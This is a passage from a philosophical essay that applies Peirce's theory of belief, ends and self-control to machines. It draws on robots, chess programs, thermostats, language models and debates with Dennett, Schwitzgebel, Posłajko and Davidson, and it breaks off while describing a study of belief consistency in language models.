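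People also set the standard of success for both systems. Dreamer 4 learned to predict rewards from tasks that people had marked in the recordings, and in the real game it followed a list of instructions from one task to the next. Zweiger and colleagues scored SEAL with ready-made questions. They suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context, but people would still have given it the aim of answering them correctly. Herbert wanted to keep the lady from burning, and whether a machine could have an aim of its own in that sense is a separate question from whether it can rehearse.

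It is harder to say what effort would be in a machine. In the update formula, a larger *α* does what Peirce thought effort does, because it makes each rehearsal count for more. At 0.9, a single rehearsal would raise "smother the flames" from 0 to 0.9. SEAL can choose a similar setting for itself. In a second experiment, Zweiger and colleagues gave a small model puzzles with coloured grids. The model planned its own practice by choosing how to vary the examples, how large the changes to its weights should be and how many times to go over the material. After it was trained to make these choices, 72.5% of its plans led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. Without any change to its weights, the model solved none of the puzzles. The researchers had picked puzzles they knew it could solve with the right settings, so the figures measure how well it planned its practice rather than its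 general ability at such puzzles.

Choosing a high setting takes no effort from the model, whereas a boy who makes himself picture a burning woman night after night has to overcome some reluctance. If effort matters only because it makes a habit last, a large enough *α* can replace it. But Peirce's comparison with a command suggests that effort has another function. West holds that an imagined line of conduct has practical force only when the person adopts it as his own, and Peirce's "stamp of approval" is an act of adoption.

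Dreamer 4 has no separate step for deciding whether to adopt a response that succeeded in imagination. Responses that score better in the imagined game become more likely in the real one. Herbert might have found in imagination that knocking the lady to the floor was the surest method, and still have decided against it because she was frail. Dreamer 4 could reject a successful response for such a reason only if that reason were already part of what it had learned to count as a reward.

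## What would it take for a machine to have a purpose of its own?

Because Herbert wanted the lady to be safe, he could turn down a rescue that would have hurt her. Peirce's general form for a belief includes a motive because a belief gives someone a reason to act only if they want something. A man who wanted nothing could believe that the river was full of crocodiles and still have no reason to stay out of the water or to go in.

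Deliberate habits also need a purpose because someone who examines a habit has to ask whether it serves his aims. Schmidt concludes from Peirce's many versions of the pragmatic maxim that the meaning of a concept lies in the deliberate conduct of the people who interpret it, not in the law-governed behaviour of the thing it describes. A machine without purposes would behave according to laws, as salt does, but it would have no conduct for its beliefs to guide.

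### What Peirce meant by an end

The 1906 manuscript that calls a yacht a reasoning machine also defines what it is to have an end. An object has an end if it tends to bring about a certain kind of result and, when one mechanism for doing so is blocked, brings about the same kind of result by other means. The more alternative means there are, the higher the degree of this tendency.

Hulswit (1996), in *Teleology*, quotes a similar definition from 1902, which adds that the tendency need hold only "within limits" and that the second route must be independent of the first. He also quotes an example from that year, in which Peirce's desire for fresh air may cause him to get up, cross the room and open the window. If the window is stuck, he can open the door. A draught that blows the window open produces the same result, but if the catch holds, the draught has no second route to that result.

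Neither definition mentions consciousness. Peirce used the term "final cause" for an end that governs a process. In *Natural Classes*, also from 1902, he called it a widespread error to think that a final cause must be a purpose, since a purpose is only the form of final cause we know best. A machine could therefore have an end without feeling any desire.

Peirce contrasted final causes with efficient causes, which simply push. He imagined shooting at an eagle in flight. His purpose is to hit the bird, so he aims a little ahead of it. Once the bullet leaves the rifle, only efficient causation is at work, so the bullet does not change course if the eagle swoops aside.

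A purpose needs mechanical causes to carry it out. Peirce compared the purpose to a court and the mechanical causes to its sheriff, since a court with nobody to enforce its judgments would not be a court. So finding a mechanical cause behind everything a machine does cannot show that the machine has no purpose. *Peirce and Formalization of Thought*, a comparison of Peirce with Searle, argues that something external compels every step a computer takes, even when it runs a learning algorithm. But when a hunter shoots at an eagle, every movement of his finger also has a mechanical cause, and he still has a purpose. A modern homing missile would turn to follow the eagle, although each movement of its fins has a mechanical cause.

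### Why a purpose is general

Peirce held that we always desire a *kind* of thing. Someone who wants an apple pie wants a pie of a certain sort, and any pie of that sort will do. A purpose can therefore persist when one way of achieving it is blocked, because many different events would fulfill it. This also explains how an end can guide present action without a future event causing a present one. A hunter's aim is a general idea that he already has, and it guides him even if he misses.

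A purpose becomes more specific as someone pursues it. In a manuscript on classification, Peirce gives the example of a man who begins by wanting cheap light. He can get it by burning something or from electricity, and if he chooses electricity, he has to decide between an incandescent lamp and an arc lamp. His purposes also limit one another. In *Natural Classes*, Peirce remarks that a brighter lamp would be better for the man's eyes but would cost more and be worse for his lungs, so he settles for something in between.

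Sometimes the purpose itself changes. Hulswit's example is a scholar who sets out to write about final causes in Peirce and ends up writing about efficient causes. Peirce thought this kind of development was essential to personality. In 1892 he wrote that the "mere carrying out of predetermined purposes is mechanical". Many machines that satisfy the definition of an end may only carry out predetermined purposes.

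### A stone, a thermostat, a chess program and a robot

A falling stone tends towards the ground, but if a ledge catches it, it stays there and does not seek another way down. Peirce nevertheless allowed that one might "without falsity" call gravity a final cause, because it brings things towards the centre of the earth. The American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), explains why laws of motion can look purposeful. The law determines what speed a falling body will have a second from now, so it seems to refer to the future. But we can use the same law to work out where the stone was a second ago, and nobody would call that earlier position its goal. Hulswit argues that for Peirce every natural process has some degree of finality, but that in mechanical processes, such as the stone's fall, the degree is negligible.

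A thermostat does slightly better. If someone opens a window, it makes up for the lost heat, but only by running the same boiler for longer. If the boiler breaks, the thermostat keeps signalling to it while the room gets cold, so it fails the test. If an engineer adds an electric heater that comes on whenever the boiler fails, the thermostat passes, but only just, because it has two ways of heating the room and can't find a third.

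A chess program passes this test easily. It looks ahead at its own moves and the opponent's possible replies, scores the positions they lead to, and chooses the move that leaves it best placed against the best reply. Suppose it is about to trap the king behind a row of pawns, and the opponent moves a pawn to let the king out. The program may then win a piece instead and force checkmate thirty moves later. An enormous number of positions count as checkmate, so the result is general. The routes that matter are the sequences of moves, and these differ even though the program finds them all by search, just as the man with the stuck window finds all of his by thinking.

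A chess program's purpose is limited to the game on the board. If its opponent steals its queen, the program may recalculate from the new position, but it will not call the arbiter.

Now take a delivery robot that engineers have trained in a warehouse. It earns 100 points for bringing a parcel to the loading bay and loses a point for every metre it travels. The short corridor is 10 metres long and the long one 14, so the robot has learned to value them at 90 and 86, and it takes the short one. One night somebody locks the door at the end of the short corridor. What the robot does next depends on how it works:

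- *With its learning switched off*, it drives to the locked door every morning. It has a fixed route and no end of its own, even if an engineer eventually retrains it. In that case the tendency to get parcels to the bay belongs to the engineer and the robot together.
- *With its learning switched on*, it scores −10 on the first morning, because it drives 10 metres and delivers nothing. If each trial moves the stored value halfway towards the latest score, the short corridor drops from 90 to 40. This is less than 86, so on the second morning the robot takes the long corridor.
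- *With a map and a planning program*, it turns round at the door and reaches the bay the same morning.

The second and third robots pass. Blocking a route shows that they have an end, but not what it is. Suppose a yellow lamp hung over the loading bay throughout the training, and the manager now moves it to the canteen. If one of these robots brings its parcels to the canteen, and finds another way there when someone shuts the nearest door, its end was to reach the lamp.

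Hulswit supports counting such programs as having ends. The biologist Ernst Mayr argued that an inner program explains goal-directed behaviour in animals and machines by mechanical causes alone. Hulswit replies that a program is general in the same way a final cause is, because the same program can exist in different materials and lead to the same kind of result from different starting points.

However, Hulswit also says that for Peirce there is no final causation without chance. He illustrates this with a limerick about a man who is dismayed to find that he is "not even a bus but a tram". A bus has to end up at its terminus but its exact movements are left open, whereas rails fix every movement of a tram. Chance seems the wrong thing to require of a machine. If a programmer made the chess program pick at random between equally good moves, its games would vary more, but its play would be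 no more directed at winning. A robot that always responds to a locked door in the same way still gets round it. The 1906 definition requires alternative routes and does not mention chance.

### Whose purpose is it?

The usual objection is that the robot's purpose is really the firm's. Engineers chose the points, managers want the deliveries, and the robot is their instrument. Peirce's 1887 remark that a machine is meant to do our business rather than its own supports this objection.

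The objection conflates causing the robot's end with having that end oneself. When the robot takes its parcels to the canteen, it is following an attraction to the lamp that the engineers' training produced, but nobody at the firm wants parcels there. The objector can call this a malfunction. Still, the robot pursues the lamp as persistently as it would have pursued the bay, so its end is not simply the firm's end passed on to it.

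A machine can usefully be compared to a soldier under orders. In the 1906 manuscript, Peirce says that when a captain orders his men to ground arms, their muscles act much as they would if his will controlled them directly. The soldiers carry out the captain's purpose, but we still credit them with purposes of their own, because they have other aims and some would refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Carrying out someone else's purpose is therefore compatible with having purposes of one's own, but does not prove that one has any.

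James Fetzer, who proposed mistakes as a test of sign use, makes a related objection about meaning. He distinguishes marks that are meaningful *for the system* that handles them from marks that are meaningful only *for its users*. A shopkeeper types 7 + 5 into a calculator to count crates of apples, and his daughter types the same thing to count the days until her birthday. The calculator goes through the same steps and shows 12 both times, and only the people know whether it means crates or days. In *Peirce and the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (2004), Fetzer concludes that computers are best viewed as devices that manipulate marks, while minds use signs in Peirce's sense. He allows that computers might still be "intelligent machines" without having minds.

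The distinction fits the calculator well, but the robot is a harder case. When the robot finds the door locked, it changes an entry on its map, and the changed entry sends it down the long corridor. It would go that way even if no human had ever looked at the map or knew how to read it. The entry therefore has a use inside the system, as part of getting to the bay. Fetzer could answer that getting to the bay matters only to the firm, so the entry's use is ultimately the firm's. That may be right, but it assumes that getting to the bay is not the robot's own purpose, which is what Fetzer would need to prove.

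Nöth surveys ten claims about "sign machines" that Susan Petrilli and Augusto Ponzio made in *Semiotics Unbounded* (2005), ranking them from weak to strong. The weakest is that such a machine is an extension of its human user, which is also true of a hammer. Stronger ones are that it is intelligent, that it is creative, and even that it shares in ethical responsibility. Nöth holds with Peirce that mind and matter are continuous, so he asks how far each claim is true. He grants machines a good deal, including rudiments of self-knowledge when they report their own faults, and he sees the first elements of self-determination in robots that learn by trial and error.

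He draws a sharper line between things with and without a purpose, though, than his premise seems to allow. He imagines that a defect in the computer controlling a guided missile causes it to kill innocent people. He says nobody calls the computer guilty, because it has no purpose and works only by efficient causation. He is right that the computer isn't guilty, but a missile that corrects its course has at least a low degree of what Peirce called an end. A thing can have an end without being answerable for it, as a wasp does when it finds a second way into the jam. If mind shades into matter without a break, we should expect purpose to come in degrees too, and a machine's purpose might be partly its own.

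### Having something at stake

Another objection is that organisms have purposes of their own because they have something to lose, whereas nothing can go well or badly for a machine. An animal that fails to find food dies, so food is good for it whatever anyone else wants, but a chess program is in the same condition whether it wins or loses.

The American pragmatist George Herbert Mead describes the biological side of purpose in *The Philosophy of the Act*. The cells of a complex animal take their nourishment from a fluid inside the body. Some cells have specialised in moving and others in taking in food, which replenishes the fluid. A deficiency in the fluid therefore has what Mead calls "organic value" for the whole animal. Peirce offers some support in *Natural Classes*, where he says that a man is like a wave because his matter is always passing in and out. A living thing has to keep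 replacing its own parts to exist, whereas somebody else replaces a robot's parts.

An engineer could give a robot something to lose. It might have to deliver parcels to earn its electricity, and a program might wipe its memory if the battery ran flat. The engineer could cancel this rule, but that doesn't by itself make the robot's stake an imitation, as a defender of the argument from life might claim. A calf's hunger is its own even though a farmer can decide whether to feed it. The defender's better argument is that the calf's body largely keeps itself alive, whereas the robot does nothing to maintain the memory it could lose. A machine that repaired itself and gathered its own energy would weaken this argument considerably.

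Even if purposes began with life, not every purpose helps a person stay alive. People go on hunger strike, and old men plant oaks they will never see grown. A defender of the view that purposes depend on life can say that such aims develop out of bodily needs and would be impossible in something that had never had any. But this is a claim about how people came to have purposes, and it would rule out machines only if there were no other way to acquire them, which the defender has not shown.

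It is also unclear how much of this is necessary for belief. A man who no longer cares whether he lives can still believe that the last train leaves at midnight and tell a stranger to hurry.

### Can it revise its ends?

If an end that came from outside cannot be one's own, then many human ends are not our own either. Evolution gave us hunger and fear, and our parents and teachers gave us much of the rest. Peirce went further than most in accepting this. In the passage about the eagle, he says that he receives and transmits "ideal influence" and is only its vehicle. Nöth quotes an earlier remark, from 1868, in which Peirce imagines words telling a man that he means nothing they have not taught him.

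John Dewey, another American pragmatist, argued in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922) that a habit can be deeply ours even if we never chose it. He wrote that a habit such as gambling has a hold on us "because we are the habit", even if the gambler, who never set out to acquire it, likes to think of it as an outside force. By the same reasoning, the robot's purpose could be its own even though engineers put it there.

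Engineers make a robot as a means to their own purposes, whereas evolution had no purpose in producing us. But this difference does not by itself mean that the robot's purposes belong to the engineers. Parents sometimes have a child because they need someone to take over the farm, and that does not make the child's purposes theirs, even if she does take it over and likes the work.

On its own, however, Dewey's point makes ownership too easy. A thermostat never chose 20 degrees, and one could say that it *is* its setting. The farmer's daughter differs from the thermostat because she can ask whether she ought to go on farming, and can stop. She need not have invented her purpose, but she must be able to criticise it. This is the power found in Peirce's higher grades of self-control, applied to ends rather than to the habits that serve them. In *What Makes a Reasoning Sound?* (1903), he describes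 reason as something that "expects endlessly to improve its results", so none of its results so far permanently settles what to aim at.

Criticising an end usually means comparing it with a wider one. Suppose the loading bay floods, and every parcel the robot leaves there is ruined. A robot whose only end is to reach the bay will keep finding ways round the barriers the staff put up, and the better it is at this, the more parcels it ruins. A robot that also had the wider end of getting parcels to customers undamaged could give up going to the bay because that no longer serves the wider end. Hulswit cites the Peirce scholar T. L. Short for the view that new ends arise as new means of fulfilling a more general end that is already in effect.

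A critic will say that the engineers must then have supplied the wider end, so the same problem arises for that end. That is true, but the farmer's daughter also got the ideals by which she judges farming from somewhere. The critic needs a difference between her and the robot other than that the robot is a machine. If the difference is that she is alive, he has to explain why being alive matters for criticising an end unrelated to survival. If it is that she can in time question any of her ends, while the robot can question only those its designers chose in advance, the difference is real, but better machines might remove it.

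To test whether a machine can have its own purposes, researchers could give it an aim that conflicts with a wider aim it already has, without mentioning the conflict, and see whether it notices. A robot's ability to get around locked doors would not be enough evidence. A machine that dropped the narrower aim might still be following a rule written for such cases, so the conflict would have to be one its designers had not foreseen. The machine would also have to maintain the change after the test, but reverse it if it learned that it had misjudged the conflict. If its aim shifted whenever a user rephrased a request, the aim would be the user's, if anyone's, rather than the machine's.

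A machine may not need a purpose of its own to have beliefs. Peirce's general form requires a motive but places no condition on where the motive comes from. The bookkeeper acts on his belief about the March figures whether he cares about the firm or only about his wages. A robot that uses what it has learned about the doors to serve whatever end it is given, such as reaching the bay today and the canteen tomorrow, has the kind of readiness that the form describes. If it could not criticise those ends, it would still lack the highest grades of self-control, but it could be wrong about a door and correct itself.

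## Is behaving like a believer enough?

If the delivery robot turns round at the locked door and takes the long corridor, someone watching might say it believes the short one is blocked. Several philosophers think this could be literally true, even if nothing inside the robot resembles a brain and it never examines its own habits. In their view, to believe something is to fit a certain pattern of actual and potential behaviour. This view is the main rival to Peirce's definition, because it drops his requirement of self-control.

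### A thermostat with three beliefs

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy applied this view to a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too warm. He ascribed to it only three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and the goal that the room should be OK. He admitted that we can understand a thermostat without any of this, and that he meant the example partly as a provocation.

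His reasons for ascribing beliefs to machines were practical. Even someone who has the complete text of a program often cannot observe its current state, and simulating the program might be a billion times too slow. In the 1970s many people shared one large computer, and a user might complain that it would not run his program. A technician could guess that the computer believed the user had used up his quota, or believed that his program had just run, and could test these guesses while knowing little about how the system worked inside.

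McCarthy also held that the beliefs we ascribe to a machine should be largely consistent, change sensibly with new observations and lead to actions that serve its goals. We should ascribe no more beliefs than we need. By these criteria, we should ascribe none to a stone. The thermostat has no beliefs about the weather or about its own beliefs, and it need not understand the concept "too cold".

When McCarthy's own house was too hot upstairs, he wondered which of its thermostats was mistaken. Neither was; a valve had stuck, and the system could not detect that it had failed to shut off the hot water. McCarthy wanted a system that would know whether its actions had succeeded and adapt if they had not. He saw this as an improvement to something that already had beliefs, whereas for Peirce it would be a step towards having them.

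### The lectern and the Martians

If a thermostat can have beliefs, perhaps anything can. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) considered the lectern in his lecture room. If we say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we correctly predict that it will not move. But we knew that already, so attributing beliefs to the lectern does not help us predict anything new.

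Treating people, animals and some machines as rational agents helps us a great deal in predicting what they will do. We work out what the thing ought to believe and want given its situation, then predict that it will act in ways that would satisfy its wants if its beliefs were true. Dennett called this method the intentional stance. He held that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way, over a wide range, is a believer in the fullest sense.

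This seems to make belief depend on how clever the observer is. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle in a stockbroker's body would not need to mention his beliefs. Dennett replied that they would still miss something real. The broker could order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone or in writing, with countless different movements, and have much the same effect on the market. The Martians could predict each movement without seeing what these ways of ordering shares have in common.

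Dennett agreed that a thermostat is a very poor example of a believer. An engineer could connect the same device to a water tank or a train, so little about it makes its states concern heat in particular. He imagined adding an eye that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. The more an engineer adds, the fewer other jobs the device could do, and the more reason we have to say that its beliefs are about the temperature of the room. Dennett therefore thought that a system needs a complex interior to pass his test, even though the test is only of behaviour.

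*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter rule, that we should explain behavior by beliefs and desires only when no single mechanism explains the same cases. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. No single chemical or mechanical explanation covers just those cases, but saying that the animal wants food and thinks it knows where to find some does. A thermostat needs no such description, because one simple mechanism explains everything it does. The rule resembles Peirce's test for having an end, which also requires one kind of result reached by many routes.

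### Schwitzgebel's plaid dungarees

Eric Schwitzgebel defends a broader version of this view in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* (2026). Superficialism holds that whether someone believes something depends entirely on fairly observable facts about them, not on deeper facts about their brain or how they process information. Schwitzgebel's surface facts include what they would do, consciously experience and infer.

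Schwitzgebel gives the example of a woman who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. She would say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them and think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. She might also put some on to drive away an unwelcome suitor. For him, having this belief is like being an extravert. An extravert's brain explains why she behaves as she does, but she would be just as extraverted if a quite different brain made her act and feel the same way.

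He argues against the alternative, that belief requires a particular inner architecture, in three ways:

- *Intuition.* An alien with nothing like our brain sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees, recoils and from then on acts, thinks and feels as the woman does. Most of us would say that it finds them hideous. We would not say so of a person with an ordinary brain who had none of these tendencies.
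- *Usefulness.* Suppose we kept "belief" for creatures with our architecture and used "schmelief" for others who act, think and feel as we do. We would soon want a third word for what the two have in common, and it would be the one we used most.
- *Science.* An account based on human architecture would be a theory of human belief, and would settle the question about aliens and machines before anyone had looked into it.

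Architecture can still be evidence. For instance, we could look inside the office's table and its network to predict which of them might handle dates in 2028. But we would then be learning about potential behaviour, which Schwitzgebel already counts as part of the surface.

### Does belief need consciousness?

Schwitzgebel includes experience because we care about it. We want to know what a friend would secretly think of a present as well as what she would say. If someone condemned plaid dungarees in every conversation but felt delight whenever she saw them, we would hesitate to say that she found them hideous. He concludes that a being with no experiences could be at most a borderline believer, because it would lack an important part of the pattern.

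On Schwitzgebel's account, a person can believe something without having any experience at the moment. A sleeping woman still believes that dungarees are hideous, because she would feel revolted if she were awake and saw some. Schwitzgebel can therefore agree with Peirce that belief is not a momentary feeling. They differ about a being that would never feel anything. Peirce's 1907 definition excludes such a being only if self-control requires consciousness.

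The dungarees example favours Schwitzgebel, because finding something hideous is partly a matter of how one feels. It is less clear what feeling adds to the belief that the pills are in the second drawer. A nurse may go to that drawer every evening while thinking about her holiday. She might feel surprised if it were empty, but we mostly want to know where she will look and what she will tell a colleague. Schwitzgebel's argument from what we care about therefore makes consciousness more important for some beliefs than for others.

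Schwitzgebel expects experts to disagree for a long time about whether AI systems are conscious. Meanwhile, he suggests, we can speak of "belief\*", which requires the right behaviour and inferences but leaves consciousness open. A language model believes\* that Paris is the capital of France if it:

- consistently says so when someone asks;
- usually relies on the fact when it matters to another answer;
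- rarely denies it or claims not to know;
- draws the obvious conclusions from it;
- keeps to all this unless it meets evidence against it.

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements correctly in the same reply and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He thought that models of that time lacked a belief\* about such matters but might well have one about Paris. *Still “Talking About Large Language Models”* (2024) also treats the question as one of degree. It starts with a bare model that only assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, and argues that talk of belief needs fewer qualifications as systems built on such models become more sophisticated.

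Robots will make the word "belief" harder to avoid. If someone moves the pills while a nursing robot is out of the room, and it returns to the old drawer and asks who took them, we will naturally say that it thought they were there. Schwitzgebel predicts that people will forget to pronounce the asterisk, and that the meaning of "belief" will change as a result. That may well happen, but a change in the word's meaning would not show that the robot has what Peirce called a belief.

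### Posłajko's higher bar

Krzysztof Posłajko, in *Defending Minimal Non-Realism* (2026), agrees that we ascribe beliefs on superficial grounds, but thinks that ordinary people then make a mistake. They decide from a man's conduct that he believes the sea is cold, then infer that some stored inner state causes the conduct. Posłajko sees no good evidence for inner states that match our ascriptions. He still accepts that people have beliefs, much as he accepts that there are heads of state. Heads of state are real, but they have little of interest in common beyond what the definition contains.

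Schwitzgebel doubts that ordinary people are so committed to inner causes. We say that a man acted "because" he believed something, but we also say that a glass broke because it was fragile, without supposing that fragility is a separate thing inside it. Posłajko thinks the causal reading is simpler, but admits he has no quick proof of it.

Posłajko and Schwitzgebel also disagree about robots. Posłajko imagines a cross between a chatbot and a robot vacuum cleaner that answers questions, argues for its answers and uses its information to reach goals that someone has set. Schwitzgebel would grant it belief\* if it were consistent enough. Posłajko says it may still not be a true believer, because it has no plans or motives of its own. He wants to be able to call some things mere imitations, and notes that even Dennett, who had long defended the view that machines can have beliefs, called language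 models "counterfeit people" in 2023.

An imitation should differ from the real thing somewhere, and Posłajko is right that a superficialist can look for the difference in a wider range of behaviour. It is less clear why the superficialist should look for independent motives in particular, since the bookkeeper needed none to believe that the March figures balanced. Posłajko adds that, because belief has no hidden essence, we should also ask whether calling robots believers would serve our social and moral aims. This is a good question about how to use the word "believer", but the answer could change even if the robots stayed the same.

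### One act, many beliefs

The British philosopher Richard Braithwaite gave the simplest version of the behavioural view in 1932, when he wrote that to believe a proposition is to be disposed to act as if it were true. Engel collects several objections to this view.

The best-known objection is that what a belief leads someone to do depends on what they want, which is why Peirce's general form includes a motive. In an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, a man who believes that the ice is thin may warn children away, but if he wants his worst enemy dead, he may advise that enemy to walk across. Posłajko concludes that very little follows from the fact that someone believes the sea is cold, beyond a readiness to say so. This goes too far, because a person's other actions narrow the possible explanations. Someone who keeps off the ice may think it is thin or may dislike skating. If she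 then crosses it to rescue a dog, without testing it first, dislike of skating becomes the better explanation.

People also act as if something were true when they do not believe it, as liars and actors do. Peirce's "would-be" helps here, because a liar would act differently if he thought nobody could find out. A related difficulty is that people can be ready to form a belief they do not yet have. A man who is talking too loudly may not believe that he is, although he would agree the moment someone told him. Similarly, when a program works out that 17 times 23 is 391, its correct answer does not show that it believed this before anyone asked.

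Finally, some beliefs seem to have no effect on behaviour. The philosopher Galen Strawson argued that there could be creatures whose beliefs had none, even potentially. Engel answers that a belief might lead only to other thoughts, but that a belief with no causes or effects anywhere in a creature's mind is not credible. This widens Braithwaite's definition to include inference, as Schwitzgebel's does. Peirce set a stricter standard in 1898, when he said that belief has no place in pure science. A scientist provisionally adds a proposition to his list of premises, whereas full belief is "willingness to act upon the proposition in vital crises". By that standard, most of what a historian holds about the Hittites is not full belief, which is hard to accept if she would stake her reputation on it.

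### What Peirce adds to the pattern

Peirce agreed with the superficialists about much of this. In 1878 he counted two people as sharing a belief if they would act alike in every possible situation, whatever was going on inside them. His 1907 definition also requires acquisition and control. Schwitzgebel rejects the acquisition requirement because he thinks a believer's history matters only if the dispositions depend on it. The example of the copied network supports his view, because the copy would respond exactly as the original does.

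Control is harder to dismiss, because it too is a matter of what something would do. Suppose two firms use programs to sort customers' complaints. One program checks its own results, detects that it often mistakes jokes for threats, and changes how it sorts them. The other never checks its results, but an engineer finds and corrects the same fault each night. On an ordinary day the two perform equally well. If the engineer falls ill, only the first will continue to improve.

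A superficialist can therefore accept that the difference is real and still ask why belief should depend on it. Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief\* already require a model to respond to evidence against what it says. Peirce also required that a believer be able to correct the habit behind the mistake. If we choose a concept of belief by what we care about, as Schwitzgebel recommends, this extra requirement counts in Peirce's favour. We trust a doctor's opinion partly because we expect her to notice when her way of reaching such opinions has led her to a mistake.

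Posłajko denies that people have quite this power. In his account, we pick up ways of reasoning without intending to, others criticise them, and further unintentional processes may then improve them. Nobody simply decides to adopt a rule of logic, since applying it would already require some logic. Peirce could agree about the most basic rules, because he held that all control starts from habits that nobody has criticised. But the doctor may learn that she overlooks common illnesses, resolve to consider them first and practise until she does. Posłajko would have to say that her resolution, as a resolution, did not cause the change. He admits that this may be a serious drawback of his view.

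### Davidson's missing coin

The American philosopher Donald Davidson required more for belief than any of the superficialists did, and in one respect more than Peirce did. He held that nobody can have a belief without grasping that beliefs can be false. Suppose a man believes there is a coin in his pocket, and finds the pocket empty. If he is surprised, and not merely startled, he notices that what he believed differs from what is so. He therefore has a belief about a belief. Davidson thought that only a creature capable of such surprise could have beliefs, and that only a creature with language could have the idea of a truth independent of itself.

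Davidson applied this to a dog that chases a cat and barks up an oak, although the cat has gone up a maple. We say that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, but it is unclear what would make it true or false that the dog thinks the cat is in the oldest tree. Davidson took this as a sign that the dog lacks the other beliefs, about trees and much else, that would together give its supposed belief a definite content.

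Adina Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), objects that Davidson's argument uses "concept of belief" in more than one sense. In a demanding sense, having the concept means understanding that other people can be mistaken. Psychologists test this by moving a toy while its owner is away and asking a child where the owner will look. Many three-year-olds point to the new place, though they already talk about what they want and where things are. If Davidson meant the demanding sense, these children would have no beliefs. In a weaker sense, having the concept means only being aware that things are a certain way whatever one thinks, and it is unclear why that should need language. Roskies concludes that on any consistent reading, research on animals and infants refutes one of Davidson's premises, though she notes that unpublished work by the psychologist Susan Carey questioned some of that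 research.

Davidson admitted he could not prove the step from objective truth to language. His point about surprise is more persuasive, and Peirce made a similar one. In the 1905 passage that describes belief as mostly unconscious, Peirce said a belief lasts until some surprise begins to dissolve it. But surprise in Peirce's sense need only upset a habit, whereas Davidson's requires the thought "I was wrong". A robot that expects an open door and meets a locked one can be surprised in Peirce's sense without being surprised in Davidson's.

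### Chickens and small children

Frank Ramsey gave the example of a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar because such caterpillars have made it ill. Engel sets out its choices:

| | If the caterpillar is poisonous | If the caterpillar is edible |
|---|---|---|
| The chicken eats it | upset stomach | good dinner |
| The chicken leaves it | no upset stomach | missed dinner |

Ramsey thought we might call a chicken's avoidance of a caterpillar a belief that the caterpillar is poisonous, because avoiding it is useful only if it is poisonous. The chicken has a motive and a habit in Peirce's strict sense, acquired by experience. But it presumably never asks whether it was right to judge all such caterpillars by a few. A child of eighteen months who goes to the cupboard where her father keeps the biscuits presumably doesn't question her habit either. If both have beliefs, Peirce's 1907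 definition is too strong or describes only one kind of belief.

A follower of Peirce could deny that young children have beliefs. But by Schwitzgebel's argument about "schmelief", we would then need another word for what a child has in common with her father when both go to the cupboard for biscuits, and we would use it constantly. The denial also fits poorly with what Peirce wrote in 1877, when he compared belief with the involuntary watering of the mouth at the smell of a peach.

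Reading "self-controlled" as a capacity accounts for adults who could examine their beliefs but never have, but not for the child, who cannot yet do so, or the chicken, which never will be able to. The child will probably learn, but if that were enough to make her a believer now, a thermostat that an engineer planned to improve would count as one too.

Requiring less self-control for belief is more promising. Peirce thought animals have more than one grade of self-control. If the chicken gets very hungry, tries one of the caterpillars, comes to no harm and starts eating them again, experience has corrected its habit. But the self-tuning heating controller also corrects itself by results. Anyone who counts the chicken as a believer for this reason must also count the controller, or point to another difference, such as the much wider range of things the chicken can learn about and act on.

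Engel's own solution is to distinguish beliefs that are simply habits from commitments, which a person has considered and can defend, doubt or withdraw. Without this distinction, he argues, changing one's mind through inquiry would be no different from changing it under hypnosis. A commitment can become habitual, so it is still a disposition, but a reflective one. On this view, the chicken and the child have beliefs, and the 1907 definition describes commitments.

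This fits the examples best, although it means that Peirce did not define belief in general. It also means that a machine might have beliefs in the way the chicken does, without being able to commit itself to anything. The boundary between having beliefs and being able to commit oneself to them need not be sharp. At three, the child finds the biscuit tin empty and looks somewhere else. At five she says, "I thought they were in there." At ten she may ask herself why she still believes her brother when he tells her where the biscuits are.

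## Do language models have stable habits that guide what they do?

Ramsey's chicken at least has a habit that determines which caterpillars it eats. A language model that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France has shown much less. Schwitzgebel's conditions for crediting it with something like a belief suggest four tests. The model should give the same answer however the question is worded, use that answer when carrying out tasks, keep to it when a user flatters or bullies it, and give it up for good evidence. It is hard to pass both of the last two tests, since a system could pass the third by never changing its answer and the fourth by changing it whenever anyone objected.

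### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, examined the first two points together. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three fields. In the first, a model reads a patient's profile from an American health survey and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judges whether a particular player is one. In the third, it reads about a social-science experiment and predicts whether one group of subjects scored higher on average than another.

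Smolin and Wilder asked 16 separate questions about each case. Three asked how likely something was, for instance as a number or on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. One of these simply asked the model to decide, and the other 12 were four decisions, each put in three ways. For a kidney patient, one of the four looked like this:

- *As a rule:* screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 10%.
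- *As a bet:* gain 9 points if the patient has the disease, and lose 1 point if he does not.
- *As a cost:* missing a sick patient is 9 times as bad as screening a healthy one.

Someone who wants the best average result should say yes to all three if the probability is above 10% and no if it is below. In general, a bet that gains *r* points or loses 1 is worth taking if the probability of winning is above 1/(*r* + 1). The other versions used gains of 2, 4 and 19 points, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20% and 5%.

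If a model has a degree of belief about the patient, a single hidden number should lie behind all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder estimated that number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. In a simplified form, their formula for decisions is:

*odds of a yes = (odds of the believed probability ÷ odds of the threshold)^β*

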